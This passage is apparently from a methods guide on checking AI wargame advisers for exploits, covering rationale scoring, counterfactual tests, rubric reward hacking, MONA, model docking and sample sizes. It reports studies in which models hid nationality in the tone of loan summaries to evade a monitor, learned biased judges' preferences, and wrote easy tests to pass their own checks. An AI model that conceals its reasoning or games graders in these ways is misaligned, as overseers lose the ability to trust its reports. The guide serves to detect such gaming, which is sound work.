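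When a plan wins for bad reasons, the rationale sometimes exposes the exploit. If the NAVTAG officer had explained the move honestly, the officer would have said that turns get shorter when missiles are on the way, which is true of the software but not of naval combat. The exploit would be harder to spot if an adviser recommended the same move and justified it with sound seamanship.

Organisers should keep the scores for reasons and results separate. An adviser who scores 20 out of 100 for reasons and 100 for results has the same average as one who scores 60 for both, but only the first needs checking for exploits.

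### What happened when forecasters were scored on process

Psychologists have compared scoring people by their reasons with scoring them by their results, though not in wargames. In the fourth year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, one of the competing teams ran an experiment with 1,850 people. Between August 2014 and June 2015, participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. The researchers told some forecasters that only their accuracy counted and others that only their process counted. They scored a hybrid group equally on both.

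Half of the process score was based on behaviour associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and including links in written justifications. The other half came from ratings by trained forecasters outside the competition. On average, about 11 of them rated each justification on whether it was useful and whether it applied the forecasting guidelines that everyone had studied.

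When the researchers averaged each group's forecasts, the group scored on outcomes had a Brier score of 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The gap between the outcome and process groups widened over the season. The differences were smaller for individual forecasters, and the hybrid group did about as well as the outcome group.

Forecasters who reported using the guidelines were more accurate in every group. But the process group, which had the most reason to use them, was the least accurate. Rewarding a habit associated with good judgement therefore doesn't necessarily improve judgement.

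The process group wrote more persuasive justifications. Readers changed their own forecasts after seeing 10.6% of them, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. But when readers changed their forecasts, their accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the justification. Someone judging an adviser's rationale could easily mistake persuasiveness for better advice.

The experiment tested only one way of scoring process, and a different one might have done better. It also favours outcome scoring more than a wargame would, because its outcomes were real events. An adjudicator decides the outcome of a wargame, so a good result there is weaker evidence of good judgement. The findings support scoring both reasons and results, and count against scoring reasons alone.

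### Testing whether the stated reasons drive the advice

An adviser can submit a sound rationale that had nothing to do with its choice. To test for this, the designer changes something the rationale relies on, then something it never mentions, and sees which change alters the advice. The adviser has to know about each change to respond to it.

Suppose two advisers both recommend the split and explain that all of Blue's units can fire at once. The designer asks each adviser 20 times under each of three briefings.

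| Briefing | Adviser A recommends the split | Adviser B recommends the split |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Narrow streets, so few units can fire at once | 3 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Open ground, but Red moves first | 17 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

Adviser A's advice follows its stated reason, but Adviser B's depends on who moves first, which is not part of its stated reason. With 20 answers per briefing, a difference of seven or more answers between two briefings is unlikely to be due to chance.

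No rationale can list everything that matters, so an adviser may be right to react to a feature its rationale left out. Before the test, an officer who knows the problem should confirm that the unmentioned feature ought not to affect the advice. The log of exploits from the design tests is a good source of features to test.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used a similar test on a language model that screened invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality did so every time.

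They then trained the model in the ordinary way, which rewards it for everything that follows from each step. Its decisions became better than was possible without nationality information, yet it almost never triggered a penalty. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply, which showed that it was still using nationality.

The model had hidden the information in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that the same figures left an otherwise identical English teacher with "very little disposable income". A judge who read only one of the summaries would have no reason to doubt that it was an honest rationale.

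This evidence comes from training an AI model that is now old on data designed to reward the trick. It shows that a model can learn to give misleading reasons without being asked to, but not how often advisers do so. Asking the adviser directly is a poor substitute for the test, since Liu and colleagues' trained model missed most of its own exploits.

### When the rationale becomes a second thing to game

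The main objection to scoring reasons is that an adviser rewarded for them will learn what the judge likes to read. In 2026, two teams showed how this happens when developers train a model on marks from a language model acting as judge.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases so they could watch a model discover them. One judge marked each answer against a rubric. A second added a bonus whenever the answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, blessings, self-praise or a certain layout. The researchers trained a small model separately on following instructions and on answering health questions, with one bias at a time.

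The model learned to exploit the judge's bias in six of the eight combinations, starting between training steps 68 and 478. This exploitation did the most harm when the judge favoured self-praise. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the unbiased judge, and 36.1 after training with the judge that favoured self-praise.

Wang and colleagues also found that the model discovered a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. This makes military rationales harder to grade, because competent officers usually mention supply, allies and the enemy's options. Early in training, an adviser will encounter those words alongside good plans, and it can learn to include them whether or not they are relevant to its own plan.

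The judge can also credit a rationale with meeting criteria that it doesn't meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. At regular intervals, a panel of three leading models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share of these that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

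They sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of mistake, each of which could easily occur in a wargame.

| Judge's mistake | Share of cases | What it could look like in a wargame |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The rubric asks for open ground and separated halves, and the rationale mentions only open ground |
| Crediting something the answer never states | 34.6% | The judge assumes the adviser knows that Red cannot rejoin, because the plan makes no sense otherwise |
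| Accepting something merely related | 29.4% | The rubric asks whether all units can fire at once, and the rationale praises Blue's firepower |

The strong judge made far fewer mistakes, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same. Even after training with the strong judge, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model's. The trained answers covered more points, but they were less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics in these experiments only awarded points, so answers lost no points for false or pointless additions. A rubric for rationales should therefore deduct points for false claims and for reasons that have no effect on the plan.

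Designers can make a rubric harder to game in other ways. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing a rubric's defects before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model doesn't keep training on the same list. A wargame designer could similarly write 20 questions and draw eight at random for each game.

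*Rubric Dropout* also gives auditors a way to spot gaming. Its method regularly has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family mark the same answers, on tasks unlike those used in training. Suppose the training judge passes an adviser on 200 criteria and the stronger judge rejects 30 of them. If the training judge passes a later version on 240 criteria and the stronger judge rejects 96, the share rejected has risen from 15% to 40%. The later version has a higher score from the training judge, but the stronger judge accepts only 144 of its passes, compared with 170 for the earlier version.

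Mahmoud and colleagues tried a check that needs no second judge, only access to the probabilities the model gives to its own words. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write the same answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two narrowed early in training. With the weak judge, it then stopped narrowing or grew at about the time the panel's scores peaked, although the training judge's scores were still rising. Across four training runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. A developer could use this gap to decide when to stop training on rationales.

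### Using rationales for audit, or rewarding approval in advance

The simplest answer to the objection is to keep the rationale score out of the reward. Organisers use it only to decide which wins to investigate and which rule to change next, so the adviser is not rewarded for writing what the judge likes. In the four-way table, a winning plan with a bad rationale goes to an exploit test, and the result decides whether the win counts.

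This rule is hard to keep, because if a sponsor drops advisers whose rationales read badly, developers will notice and train for rationales that read better. Organisers should limit what they tell developers about rationale scores, as they do with held-out results.

The same rule applies to private reasoning, the working text that many models produce before they answer. An organiser who can see an adviser's private reasoning should read it only to investigate, and never mark it. If a grader rewarded or penalised this text, the model would learn to write what the grader rewards, and auditors would lose a source of evidence about why the model gave its advice. OpenAI's stated practice in 2026 is to keep private reasoning away from automated graders.

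Audit doesn't help a developer who needs a reward to train on, and Farquhar and colleagues offer one that does not depend on the game's result. They call the method MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training gives each action credit for the rewards that come later, whereas MONA gives it credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be:

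ordinary training: credit for an action = its immediate reward + expected later rewards

MONA: credit for an action = its immediate reward + the overseer's approval

In NAVTAG, ordinary training would reward the adviser for keeping the radars off in one turn because the ship shot down missiles several turns later. Under MONA, an officer would rate the decision when the adviser made it. If the officer saw no good reason to keep the radars off, the adviser would gain nothing from the decision, even if the trick later worked and the officer didn't know about it.

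Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on programming as well as loans. A model wrote test cases for a program, then the program itself, and part of its reward came from passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so it scored highly on them and badly on a hidden set. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests and better on the hidden ones. In the loan task, the MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality hardly affected its performance.

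The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used the copy's score as the approval. The model learned to hint at nationality in a way that the frozen copy picked up. Organisers using MONA should therefore have officers rate a plan before anyone runs it through the wargame software. If staff simulate the plan first and approve it because it won, the reward will again reflect the game's flaws.

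The method does not stop tricks that need only one step. If the adviser submits a whole campaign plan at once, the plan counts as one step, and a persuasive bad plan can earn full approval. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, which in a wargame might mean approving one turn at a time. They also warn that letting the model explain itself before the rating can make one-step tricks more likely. Officers could therefore rate the move before reading the rationale, and the organisers could investigate any large change of mind afterwards.

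Requiring approval in advance also rules out some good ideas. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that expert players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Training with MONA would probably never have produced that move, because no overseer would have approved it. Sponsors who run wargames to find unexpected plans may not accept that loss. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, and nobody has tested it on an adviser in a wargame.

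The adviser also learns the officers' mistakes. An officer who believes that splitting the enemy always works will approve a plan to do so even in narrow streets, and the adviser will learn to recommend it there. But because the game's results no longer train the adviser, the organisers can use them to check the officers. If plans with high approval keep losing under one loss law and winning under another, the officers have overlooked an assumption, and the organisers should correct this oversight before training continues.

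## Checking the advice against independent models

Every variant of a wargame keeps the rules that its designer left unchanged. An independent model represents the same problem without sharing the game's designers, data or main assumptions, so it can be right where the game is wrong. Organisers run the adviser's plan in this model to see whether it still works. This takes more work than varying the rules, because someone has to build or borrow a whole model, and the result is weak evidence if that model contains the same errors as the game.

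### Running the check

The organisers first store the adviser's plan where nobody can edit it, and they keep the second model away from the adviser and its developer. If the developer sees the result and adjusts the plan, the second model has become another training game, and the organisers need a third model.

A translator then writes the plan as orders for the second model. That model may require details the plan leaves open, such as how fast Blue's 80 units move from one half of Red to the other. The translator picks one value based on the facts a commander would have and records the choice, because trying five speeds and keeping the one that wins would be retuning.

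Before the run, the organisers write down what would count as failure, compared with how the simple reference plan does in the second model. For example, they might decide that Blue's plan to split Red fails if it leaves Blue worse off than a head-on attack would.

If the plan fails in the second model, an analyst moves that model's assumptions into the game one at a time until the result changes. Suppose the game uses the square law and the second model uses the linear law. The split wins with 37 units left in the game but loses by 20 in the second model. The killing rate can't be the cause, since it doesn't affect who survives, so the analyst keeps the square-law game but limits how many units on each side can fire at once.

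| Most units per side that can fire at once | Result of the split |
|---|---|
| 20 | Red wins with 20 |
| 40 | Draw |
| 60 | Blue wins with about 32 |
| No limit | Blue wins with about 37 |

That limit explains the disagreement. The split helps if more than 40 units can fire at once, which an officer familiar with the ground can judge without knowing Lanchester's laws.

### When the translation is at fault

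A plan can also fail because the translator misread it. Suppose the translator has Blue fight both halves of Red at the same time, with 40 units against each. Under the same square law that gave Blue its win, each half of Red ends with √(50² − 40²) = 30 units, for a total of 60. The margin has dropped by 97 points, although the advice and the law haven't changed. An auditor who saw only the two scores would mistake the drop for overfitting.

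Software has started to do this kind of translation. According to Johns Hopkins APL (2025), players describe their moves in ordinary language, and the laboratory's GenWar Sim turns them into runs of AFSIM, a detailed military simulation. Setting up an AFSIM scenario often takes a team of specialists a month or more. Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* reports that GenWar Sim's language model cuts this to minutes.

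In GenWar, AFSIM's physics-based models determine who wins, rather than the language model. AFSIM also rejects nonsensical orders, such as landing 16 aircraft on the Moon. But sending 40 units against each half of Red breaks no law of physics, so a simulator could run that plan even though it is wrong. Physics is also little help in predicting what the enemy will decide to do.

GenWar could provide a good check on advice from a cruder game. But the laboratory also plans AI players that propose moves and test them in the simulation, AFSIM. An adviser that had practised in AFSIM could have fitted its advice to that simulation, so the organisers would have to check the advice in a different model.

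Two translators working separately will catch many errors, and where their orders differ, the plan may be ambiguous. The organisers can also ask someone who hasn't read the plan to describe, from the second model's log, what Blue did. If that person says Blue attacked both halves together, the translation went wrong. The adviser's developer may confirm that the orders match the plan, but only before the run.

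### Docking two models

A disagreement between models is hard to interpret unless they agree somewhere. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) described docking, a way to find out whether two models can produce the same results. They compared Axelrod's single-mechanism model of how culture spreads with Sugarscape, a simulated society that Epstein and Axtell had built for other purposes. Agreement can range from identical numbers, to results that no statistical test can tell apart, to only the same broad relationships, such as losses falling as a force grows.

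*Model alignment of anthrax attack simulations* (2004) applied the method to a defence problem. One model used equations to describe the stages of the disease across a whole population, and the other, BioWar, simulated individuals. BioWar's totals were close to those from the equations, and it also produced effects the equations could not represent.

A wargame organiser can check a detailed simulator against the square-law game by setting up a fight where the two should agree, with flat ground, identical units and everyone in range. If 80 units fight 50 and about 62 survive in the simulator, as the square law predicts, the organiser can add hills, radio delays and limited ammunition one at a time to see which makes the split fail. If only 45 survive on flat ground, the two models differ in some basic way, and the plan's failure in the simulator is not yet evidence about the plan.

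Docking goes too far if an analyst keeps adjusting the simulator until it matches the game everywhere, because the simulator is then a copy of the game and no longer an independent check. The organisers should dock the models only on plain cases, never on the adviser's plan, and then freeze the simulator.

### Two votes for one assumption

Suppose the organisers add a third model. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who became an operations researcher, devised the salvo model for missile fights between warships. Both sides fire at the same moment, defences stop some of the missiles, and the rest do damage. Let each unit fire one accurate missile, stop half a missile and die to one hit. In each exchange:

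Blue's losses = R − 0.5B and Red's losses = B − 0.5R

B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red units present when the missiles fly, and losses can't fall below zero or exceed those numbers. In the first exchange, Blue's 80 missiles meet 50 defenders, who stop 25. The other 55 destroy that half of Red. Red's 50 missiles meet 80 defenders, who stop 40, so Blue has 70 units left. Against the other half of Red, Blue scores 45 hits and takes 15, which leaves 55 Blue units against 5. Red's last five missiles all fail, and Blue ends with 55 units.

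Blue's win depends on good defences. If units stop no missiles, Blue loses 50 units while destroying half of Red, and Red's other half then wins with 20 units left. The split breaks even when each unit stops a quarter of a missile.

With defences at one half, the split does better in two of the three models, so a majority vote would accept it. But the square law and the salvo model both assume that every unit can engage at once. In narrow streets that assumption is false, so the vote would count the same error twice.

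Suppose an analyst starts out thinking the two plans are equally likely to be better, and that each model picks the better plan 70% of the time. If the three models' errors are independent, a two-to-one result for the split makes it 70% likely to be the better plan. If the square law and the salvo model are always right or wrong together, their agreement counts as only one result, which the linear law's result cancels, and the chance is 50%.

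Two models are independent about an assumption if one could be wrong about it while the other is right, so they can be independent about one assumption and not about another. An auditor can test a pair of models for independence with four questions.

| What to compare | Question | Square law and salvo model |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Did the same people, or people from the same school, build both? | No. An English engineer and an American naval officer worked some 70 years apart |
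| Data | Do both take their numbers from the same tests, exercises or intelligence? | Yes. Both use the designer's 100 equal units |
| Equations | Did one model's formulas or output go into the other? | No. One has steady fire, and the other has exchanges of missiles with defences |
| Omissions | What does neither model represent? | Limits on how many units can fire, Red's halves rejoining, retreat, supply |

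The models' omissions take the longest to audit because nobody writes them down. The auditor can ask officers what decided real fights of this kind, then mark which models represent each factor. The auditor lists any factor that neither model represents as unchecked in the report to the sponsor.

Adding the linear law to the pair addresses one of these omissions, but all three models still rule out Red's halves rejoining. If the halves rejoin before the shooting starts, the results change a good deal.

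| Model | Red's halves stay apart | Red's halves rejoin |
|---|---|---|
| Square law | Blue wins with 37 | Red wins with 60 |
| Linear law | Red wins with 20 | Red wins with 20 |
| Salvo model | Blue wins with 55 | Red wins with 70 |

The salvo model was the most favourable to the split, and it gives the worst result once the shared assumption fails.

### Interest-rate rules tuned to one economy

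The best measurements of advice tuned to one model and tried in others come from economics. A central bank moves a short-term interest rate to keep inflation steady and the economy near its capacity. Economists can write the advice as a formula:

new rate = ρ × last quarter's rate + (1 − ρ) × (normal real rate + forecast inflation) + α × (forecast inflation − target) + β × output gap

The output gap is the difference between what the economy produces and what it could sustain. An economist can tune ρ, α, β and the forecast horizon.

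Levin, Wieland and Williams (2003), in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, tuned such rules to five models of the US economy. Four were fitted to American data, and the fifth was a pair of equations derived from theory. Each rule was tuned to minimise a loss, the variance of inflation plus λ times the variance of the output gap, with a cap on how much the interest rate could jump. The researchers then ran each rule unchanged in the other four models and measured the percentage by which its loss exceeded that of the best simple rule for each model, one that reacts only to current conditions. These are the percentages for λ = 1/3.

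| Rule tuned to | Run in theory model | Run in Fuhrer-Moore | Run in Federal Reserve Board | Run in MSR | Run in Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory model | – | 174 | 33 | 5 | 14 |
| Fuhrer-Moore | 831 | – | 5 | 27 | 12 |
| Federal Reserve Board | 85 | 6 | – | 2 | 2 |
| MSR | 81 | 27 | 0 | – | 5 |
| Taylor | 10 | 22 | 17 | 20 | – |

Thirteen of the 20 transfers raised the loss by 25% or less. The Fuhrer-Moore rule would have looked respectable if checked against only the other three fitted models. But in the theory model, which is least like the Fuhrer-Moore model, its loss was more than nine times that of the best simple rule. Inflation and output change slowly in the Fuhrer-Moore model, while in the theory model they react at once to what people expect.

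The Taylor rule did well in every model, but only for that objective. When the researchers raised λ to 1 and retuned the rule, it allowed multiple equilibria in the theory model, meaning that the economy could swing without any real change to cause it. Similarly, a plan may pass a check when the sponsor wants to save units but fail it when the sponsor wants to hold ground.

With λ = 3, the rule tuned to the MSR model did as well in the Taylor model as the best simple rule when its forecasts came from the Taylor model, but its loss was 45% larger when they came from the MSR model. A wargame adviser may likewise carry over both a plan and a way of reading the battle into the second run. Organisers should record whether anyone updated the adviser's picture of events during that run, because a failed plan and an outdated reading of the battle need different repairs.

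Levin and colleagues then chose the settings that minimised the average loss over all five models. With λ = 1/3, the resulting rule raised the loss by at most 19% in any of them. But the tuning had used all five models, so none was left for an independent test. All five also assumed rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts match the model's own.

The economist Thomas Sargent had objected that the reassuring results of an earlier study by Levin and colleagues might only reflect how similar its models were. Levin and Williams (2003) responded in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models* by using three models chosen to differ. In one, people look only ahead. In another, inflation and output depend only on the past, and the third mixes the two. Every rule tuned to the forward-looking model made the backward-looking economy unstable. Rules that carry over all of last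 quarter's interest rate (ρ = 1) typically did too, and the benchmark rule that Levin and colleagues proposed after their five-model comparison is of that type.

A compromise rule still worked for a bank that cared about both output and inflation. With λ = 1/2, the rule's average loss was at most 15% above the best possible, and its loss in any single model was at most 21% above. For a bank that ignored output, no simple rule worked well in all three models, and the average loss was roughly 60% to 75% above the best possible.

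Levin and Williams also showed how to set a failure threshold. They calculated that the loss in the 1970s had been about 125% higher than in the 1990s, so they regarded a rule that raised the loss by 25% or even 50% as satisfactory and one that raised it by much more than 100% as unacceptable. Wargame organisers could similarly set theirs by asking how large a difference in losses would have changed a commander's mind in a known campaign.

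They also moved one setting of a rule away from its best value and checked how quickly the result worsened in each model. For the split, the natural setting is how many units Blue diverts to divide Red. Blue can divert up to 29 units and still win under the square law, and up to 33 in the salvo model. Under the linear law, Blue loses by the number it diverts. No size of diversion works in all three models, so the sponsor has to find out which kind of fight to expect.

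The team's earlier paper, *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1999), found that complicated interest-rate rules could be tuned closely to one model but typically did badly in the others. A wargame plan with many precise timings deserves the same suspicion. The problem is probably worse in wargames, because an enemy will study a plan for weaknesses and designers lack the decades of quarterly data that economists use to fit their models.

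### Searching in a fast model, checking in a slow one

DARPA's SCEPTER programme uses computers to search for battle plans. Detailed military simulators run too slowly to test huge numbers of plans, so DARPA's *SCEPTER* describes searching in simplified versions, then validating a few of the best plans in trusted detailed simulators and by human review. The simplifications include letting units affect only their neighbours and replacing curved relationships with straight lines. DARPA reports exploring scenarios with up to 10,000 agents at 10,000 to 100,000 times real-time speed.

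Its programme page does not list how many plans survived the detailed simulators. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop computer-aided battle planning to find opportunities and weaknesses* reports a $12 million contract for the second phase and planned spending of $39 million on the whole programme, but no validation results. The survival rate would be the most useful figure for anyone who wants to copy the method.

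How independent the trusted simulator is depends on how the contractor made the fast model. Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* describes three approaches:

- BAE Systems runs existing military simulators and trains an AI on the output to produce a cheaper imitation. Experts judge which details the imitation can leave out.
- Parallax Advanced Research has military experts draw flowcharts of what could happen next. A retired Air Force master sergeant drafted one with almost a thousand events.
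- Charles River Analytics combines human rules of thumb with patterns that software finds in data.

BAE's pair fails the audit's question about equations because the fast model was trained on the simulator's output. Checking against the simulator can still catch mistakes the fast model introduced, but not those it learned from the simulator. Parallax's flowcharts come from a different source, so a simulator would be a more independent check on them, provided the expert didn't learn the subject from the same simulator.

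Suppose plans vary independently in merit, in fit to the simulator's flaws and in fit to the fast model's own shortcuts, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The plan that scores highest of 1,000 in the fast model then leads the average plan by about 56 points there and 37 in the simulator. Validation in the simulator removes a third of the lead, but only about 19 of the remaining points are merit, and the rest are fit to the simulator's flaws.

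A guarantee of accuracy doesn't solve this. In a related effort, DARPA (2025) told prospective contractors that it wanted reduced models with bounded error to act as faster versions of the original for adjudication. The bound limits only how far the fast model can differ from the original simulator, which may itself be wrong about the war. The bound may also be too loose to compare plans. If the fast model can misstate a margin by five units, it can't reliably rank two plans that are four units apart, and a search over many plans will favour those the model overrates.

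### Several language models

Asking language models from three companies whether a plan is sound does not give an organiser three independent checks. The models do badly on the data part of the audit because their developers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models also made similar errors when they shared neither. Today's models are newer, but that pattern gives no reason to expect better models to be more independent.

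Suppose each of three models misjudges 20% of plans. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on 0.8% of plans. Now suppose that one plan in ten contains a trap that causes all three to err, such as a famous principle of war applied in the wrong place, and that their other errors are independent. Each model still misjudges 20% of plans, but all three are now wrong together on about 10%, so their unanimous approval is more than twelve times as likely to be mistaken.

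An organiser can measure how much two models' errors overlap by testing both on plans whose merit is known, for example from small games that a computer can solve completely. If each model misjudges 40 of 200 plans and their errors are independent, both would misjudge about eight of the same ones. If they share 25 errors, the organiser should treat the pair as little better than one model.

Models can also agree because of the game they are playing, which League and Dawson suspect is the case with nuclear escalation. Language models are more useful for reviewing a plan than for voting on it. If one model's review identifies an assumption that Red's halves can't rejoin, an officer can check whether the plan makes it, regardless of how many other models missed it.

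### Past battles and expert judgement

Historical cases don't depend on any modeller, but they are few and hard to match. Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*, argue that many security problems are too complex to model from first principles and have too little history to model from data, so the models are either too simple or shaped by their analysts' assumptions. Records of nuclear crises are especially scarce, and new technology may make future conflicts less like past ones.

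Even a good historical fit can mislead. In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel showed that the square law could reproduce the daily strength of the American force in the battle of Iwo Jima. But he had no daily figures for the Japanese and estimated both sides' killing rates from the same battle, so a different law might also have fitted. A stricter test would estimate the rates from one battle and use them to predict another.

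To get more data, Lakkaraju and colleagues built SIGNAL, a game that people can play many times under controlled conditions. It has three invented countries, two of them with nuclear weapons. Their paper analysed 44 games played on a board and mentioned about 500 more played online. Such data can test a model's assumptions about how people decide, which is where physics-based simulators are weakest. It can't show that a plan would work in a war, because it comes from another game with its own rules.

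Expert review catches different kinds of faults. The US Air Force has tested AI tools that write attack plans in a series of experiments called DASH. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the tools in DASH 2 were about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of their plans would not have worked, so people still had to check them. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in DASH 3, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of people's plans. These are the Air Force's own figures, and they compare the best tool with typical human performance. A plan can also have enough fuel, time and aircraft to count as viable and still lose to an enemy who does something unexpected.

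Reviewers should work separately before they compare notes. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe how analysts did this in Global 21, a US Naval War College game with more than 700 participants. The analysts kept an AI system's findings apart from their own and compared them afterwards. This stops each set of findings from influencing the other, but both come from the same game, so agreement between them can't reveal a flaw in its rules.

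Experts can also share omissions, as when officers who studied at the same college all approve of concentrating force and all forget to ask whether Red's halves can meet. Including someone from another service, or a historian of that kind of fight, takes little effort. If the reviewers can read only ten plans out of thousands, the organisers should add a few picked at random, since the top-scoring plans are the most likely to contain exploits.

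Sometimes a good plan fails because the check is wrong. If organisers had used the RSAS simulation to check a plan to attack at night, its outdated figure for night flying could have led them to reject a good plan. New ideas are especially likely to be rejected this way, because modellers and experts both rely on past experience. When the organisers trace a failure to an assumption that nobody can support with evidence, they should record the plan as disputed and name the assumption. If the stakes justify the expense, they will learn more from a field trial of that assumption, such as a night flight against a practice target, than from another model.

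## Running the series and reading the results

An organiser can apply all five measures to one adviser in a single series, as long as the developer doesn't see the results reserved for testing. At the end, the organiser has to decide whether a lower score on the held-out variants is due to overfitting, bad luck or an inconsistent umpire.

### Before the first scored game

The sponsor writes down the decision the series will inform and the largest acceptable overfitting gap. The organisers search the game for exploits, repair what they can and log the rest. They write the rule variants, hold back whole families of them, and publish a hash of the adjudication model. Then they freeze the adviser so that nobody can change it between its first and last scored games.

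The organisers also choose their comparisons in advance. An analyst who tests five held-out variants, each at the 5% significance level, has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm when the adviser does equally well in all of them. Holm's procedure corrects for this. It sorts the five p-values (each the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference) and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, or 0.01, the next with 0.05/4, or 0.0125, and so on, stopping at the first that is not below its threshold. The library *evalci* (2026) applies the correction to every comparison, including any the analyst would rather leave out.

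During the final games, the organisers keep each variant's rules fixed. Lawfare notes that wargame series often change between runs in ways that prevent comparison, and that without a control case nobody can be certain what caused a result. The simple reference plan is the control, so the organisers test it in the same final games as the adviser's plan.

### Which results the adviser may see

| Runs | Who sees the results | What the results decide |
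|---|---|---|
| Training games, on the known game and the training variants | The adviser and its developer, in full | How the adviser changes |
| Checkpoint games, on a few held-out variants | The developer, as a yes or no, a limited number of times | Whether to keep a new version |
| Final games, on unused held-out variants and the known game | The organisers and the sponsor, until the series ends | The size of the overfitting gap |
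| Runs in the independent model | The organisers and the sponsor, until the series ends | Whether the plan depends on an assumption of the game |

The final games include the known game, with fresh dice, because the score that got an adviser selected contains luck as well as fit.

An auditor then checks the records. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) reports a study of 732 board-game matches between AI players. The researchers checked each match's game, players, seats and random seed against the schedule, and reproduced the published scores with a separate calculation. In a wargame series, checking the records against the schedule would reveal whether an organiser had replayed a lost game or left one out.

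The logs have to be complete, with the board, the actions and what each player could see on every turn, because nobody can recreate an AI-played game by running it again. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language models played a cooperation game ten times under identical settings. Even with the randomness setting at zero, the ten games contained 5.5 different records on average, compared with 6.6 at 0.7. *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy-game test for language models, keeps its game software private but publishes logs with this level of detail for all 54 completed games.

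### What blocks acceptance

If an adviser is accepted whenever the held-out games show no statistically significant drop, a sponsor can get any adviser accepted by playing too few games. With four games in each condition, only a drop from four wins to none would be significant at the 5% level.

The sponsor should instead require evidence that the drop is small. If the limit is 20 points, the whole 95% confidence interval for the drop has to lie below 20. An adviser with a true win rate of 70% in both conditions has an 80% chance of passing with about 82 games per condition. An adviser whose true win rate drops by five points needs about 153 games per condition for the same chance.

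Any of these findings should block acceptance:

- The adviser's wins rely on an exploit that the designer has logged but not repaired.
- The confidence interval for the drop extends beyond the sponsor's limit.
- The plan does worse than the reference plan in the independent model, and no officer can defend the game's assumption against the model's.
- The verdict changes when the same adjudicator rules again on the same games.
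- The records are incomplete, or one of the organisers' secret codes appears in the adviser's report.

Incomplete records are not evidence for or against the quality of the advice, so the remedy is to run new final games on unused variants. A weak rationale should lead to an exploit test but not block acceptance by itself. A sponsor who overrides a block should sign a written reason, which goes into the report.

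### How many games a real drop takes

Most of the supposedly analytic wargames that League and Dawson reviewed for their essay in War on the Rocks did not adequately quantify statistical significance or run enough control games. The basic calculation is short. To detect a fall in success from 70% to 50%, the number of games per condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2² ≈ 90

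The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 0.2. The terms in the second bracket measure how much the result of a single game varies in each condition. Smaller falls take more games to detect, and a fall from 70% to 60% needs about 350 games per condition.

This is a simple case of the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide to testing language models. It assumes that every game ends in a win or a loss, that the games are independent, and that the adjudicator would give the same ruling every time.

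Miller also recommends comparing two models on the same questions, because variation in question difficulty then affects the comparison less. Wargame organisers can likewise play each scenario under both the known rules and a variant. If the results of matched games have a correlation of 0.3, organisers need about 63 matched pairs instead of 90 games per condition.

### Epstein's test of the adjudicator

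The noise floor is the share of outcomes that change when the same judge rules twice on the same moves. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured it for AI judges in a matrix-style game. He used nine games from an exercise about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Each game had 42 player actions, for a total of 378.

Players gave each action a claimed chance of success and a list of arguments for and against it. The rulebook converted the claim into a target for a 20-sided die:

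target = (100 − claimed percentage) / 5 + 1

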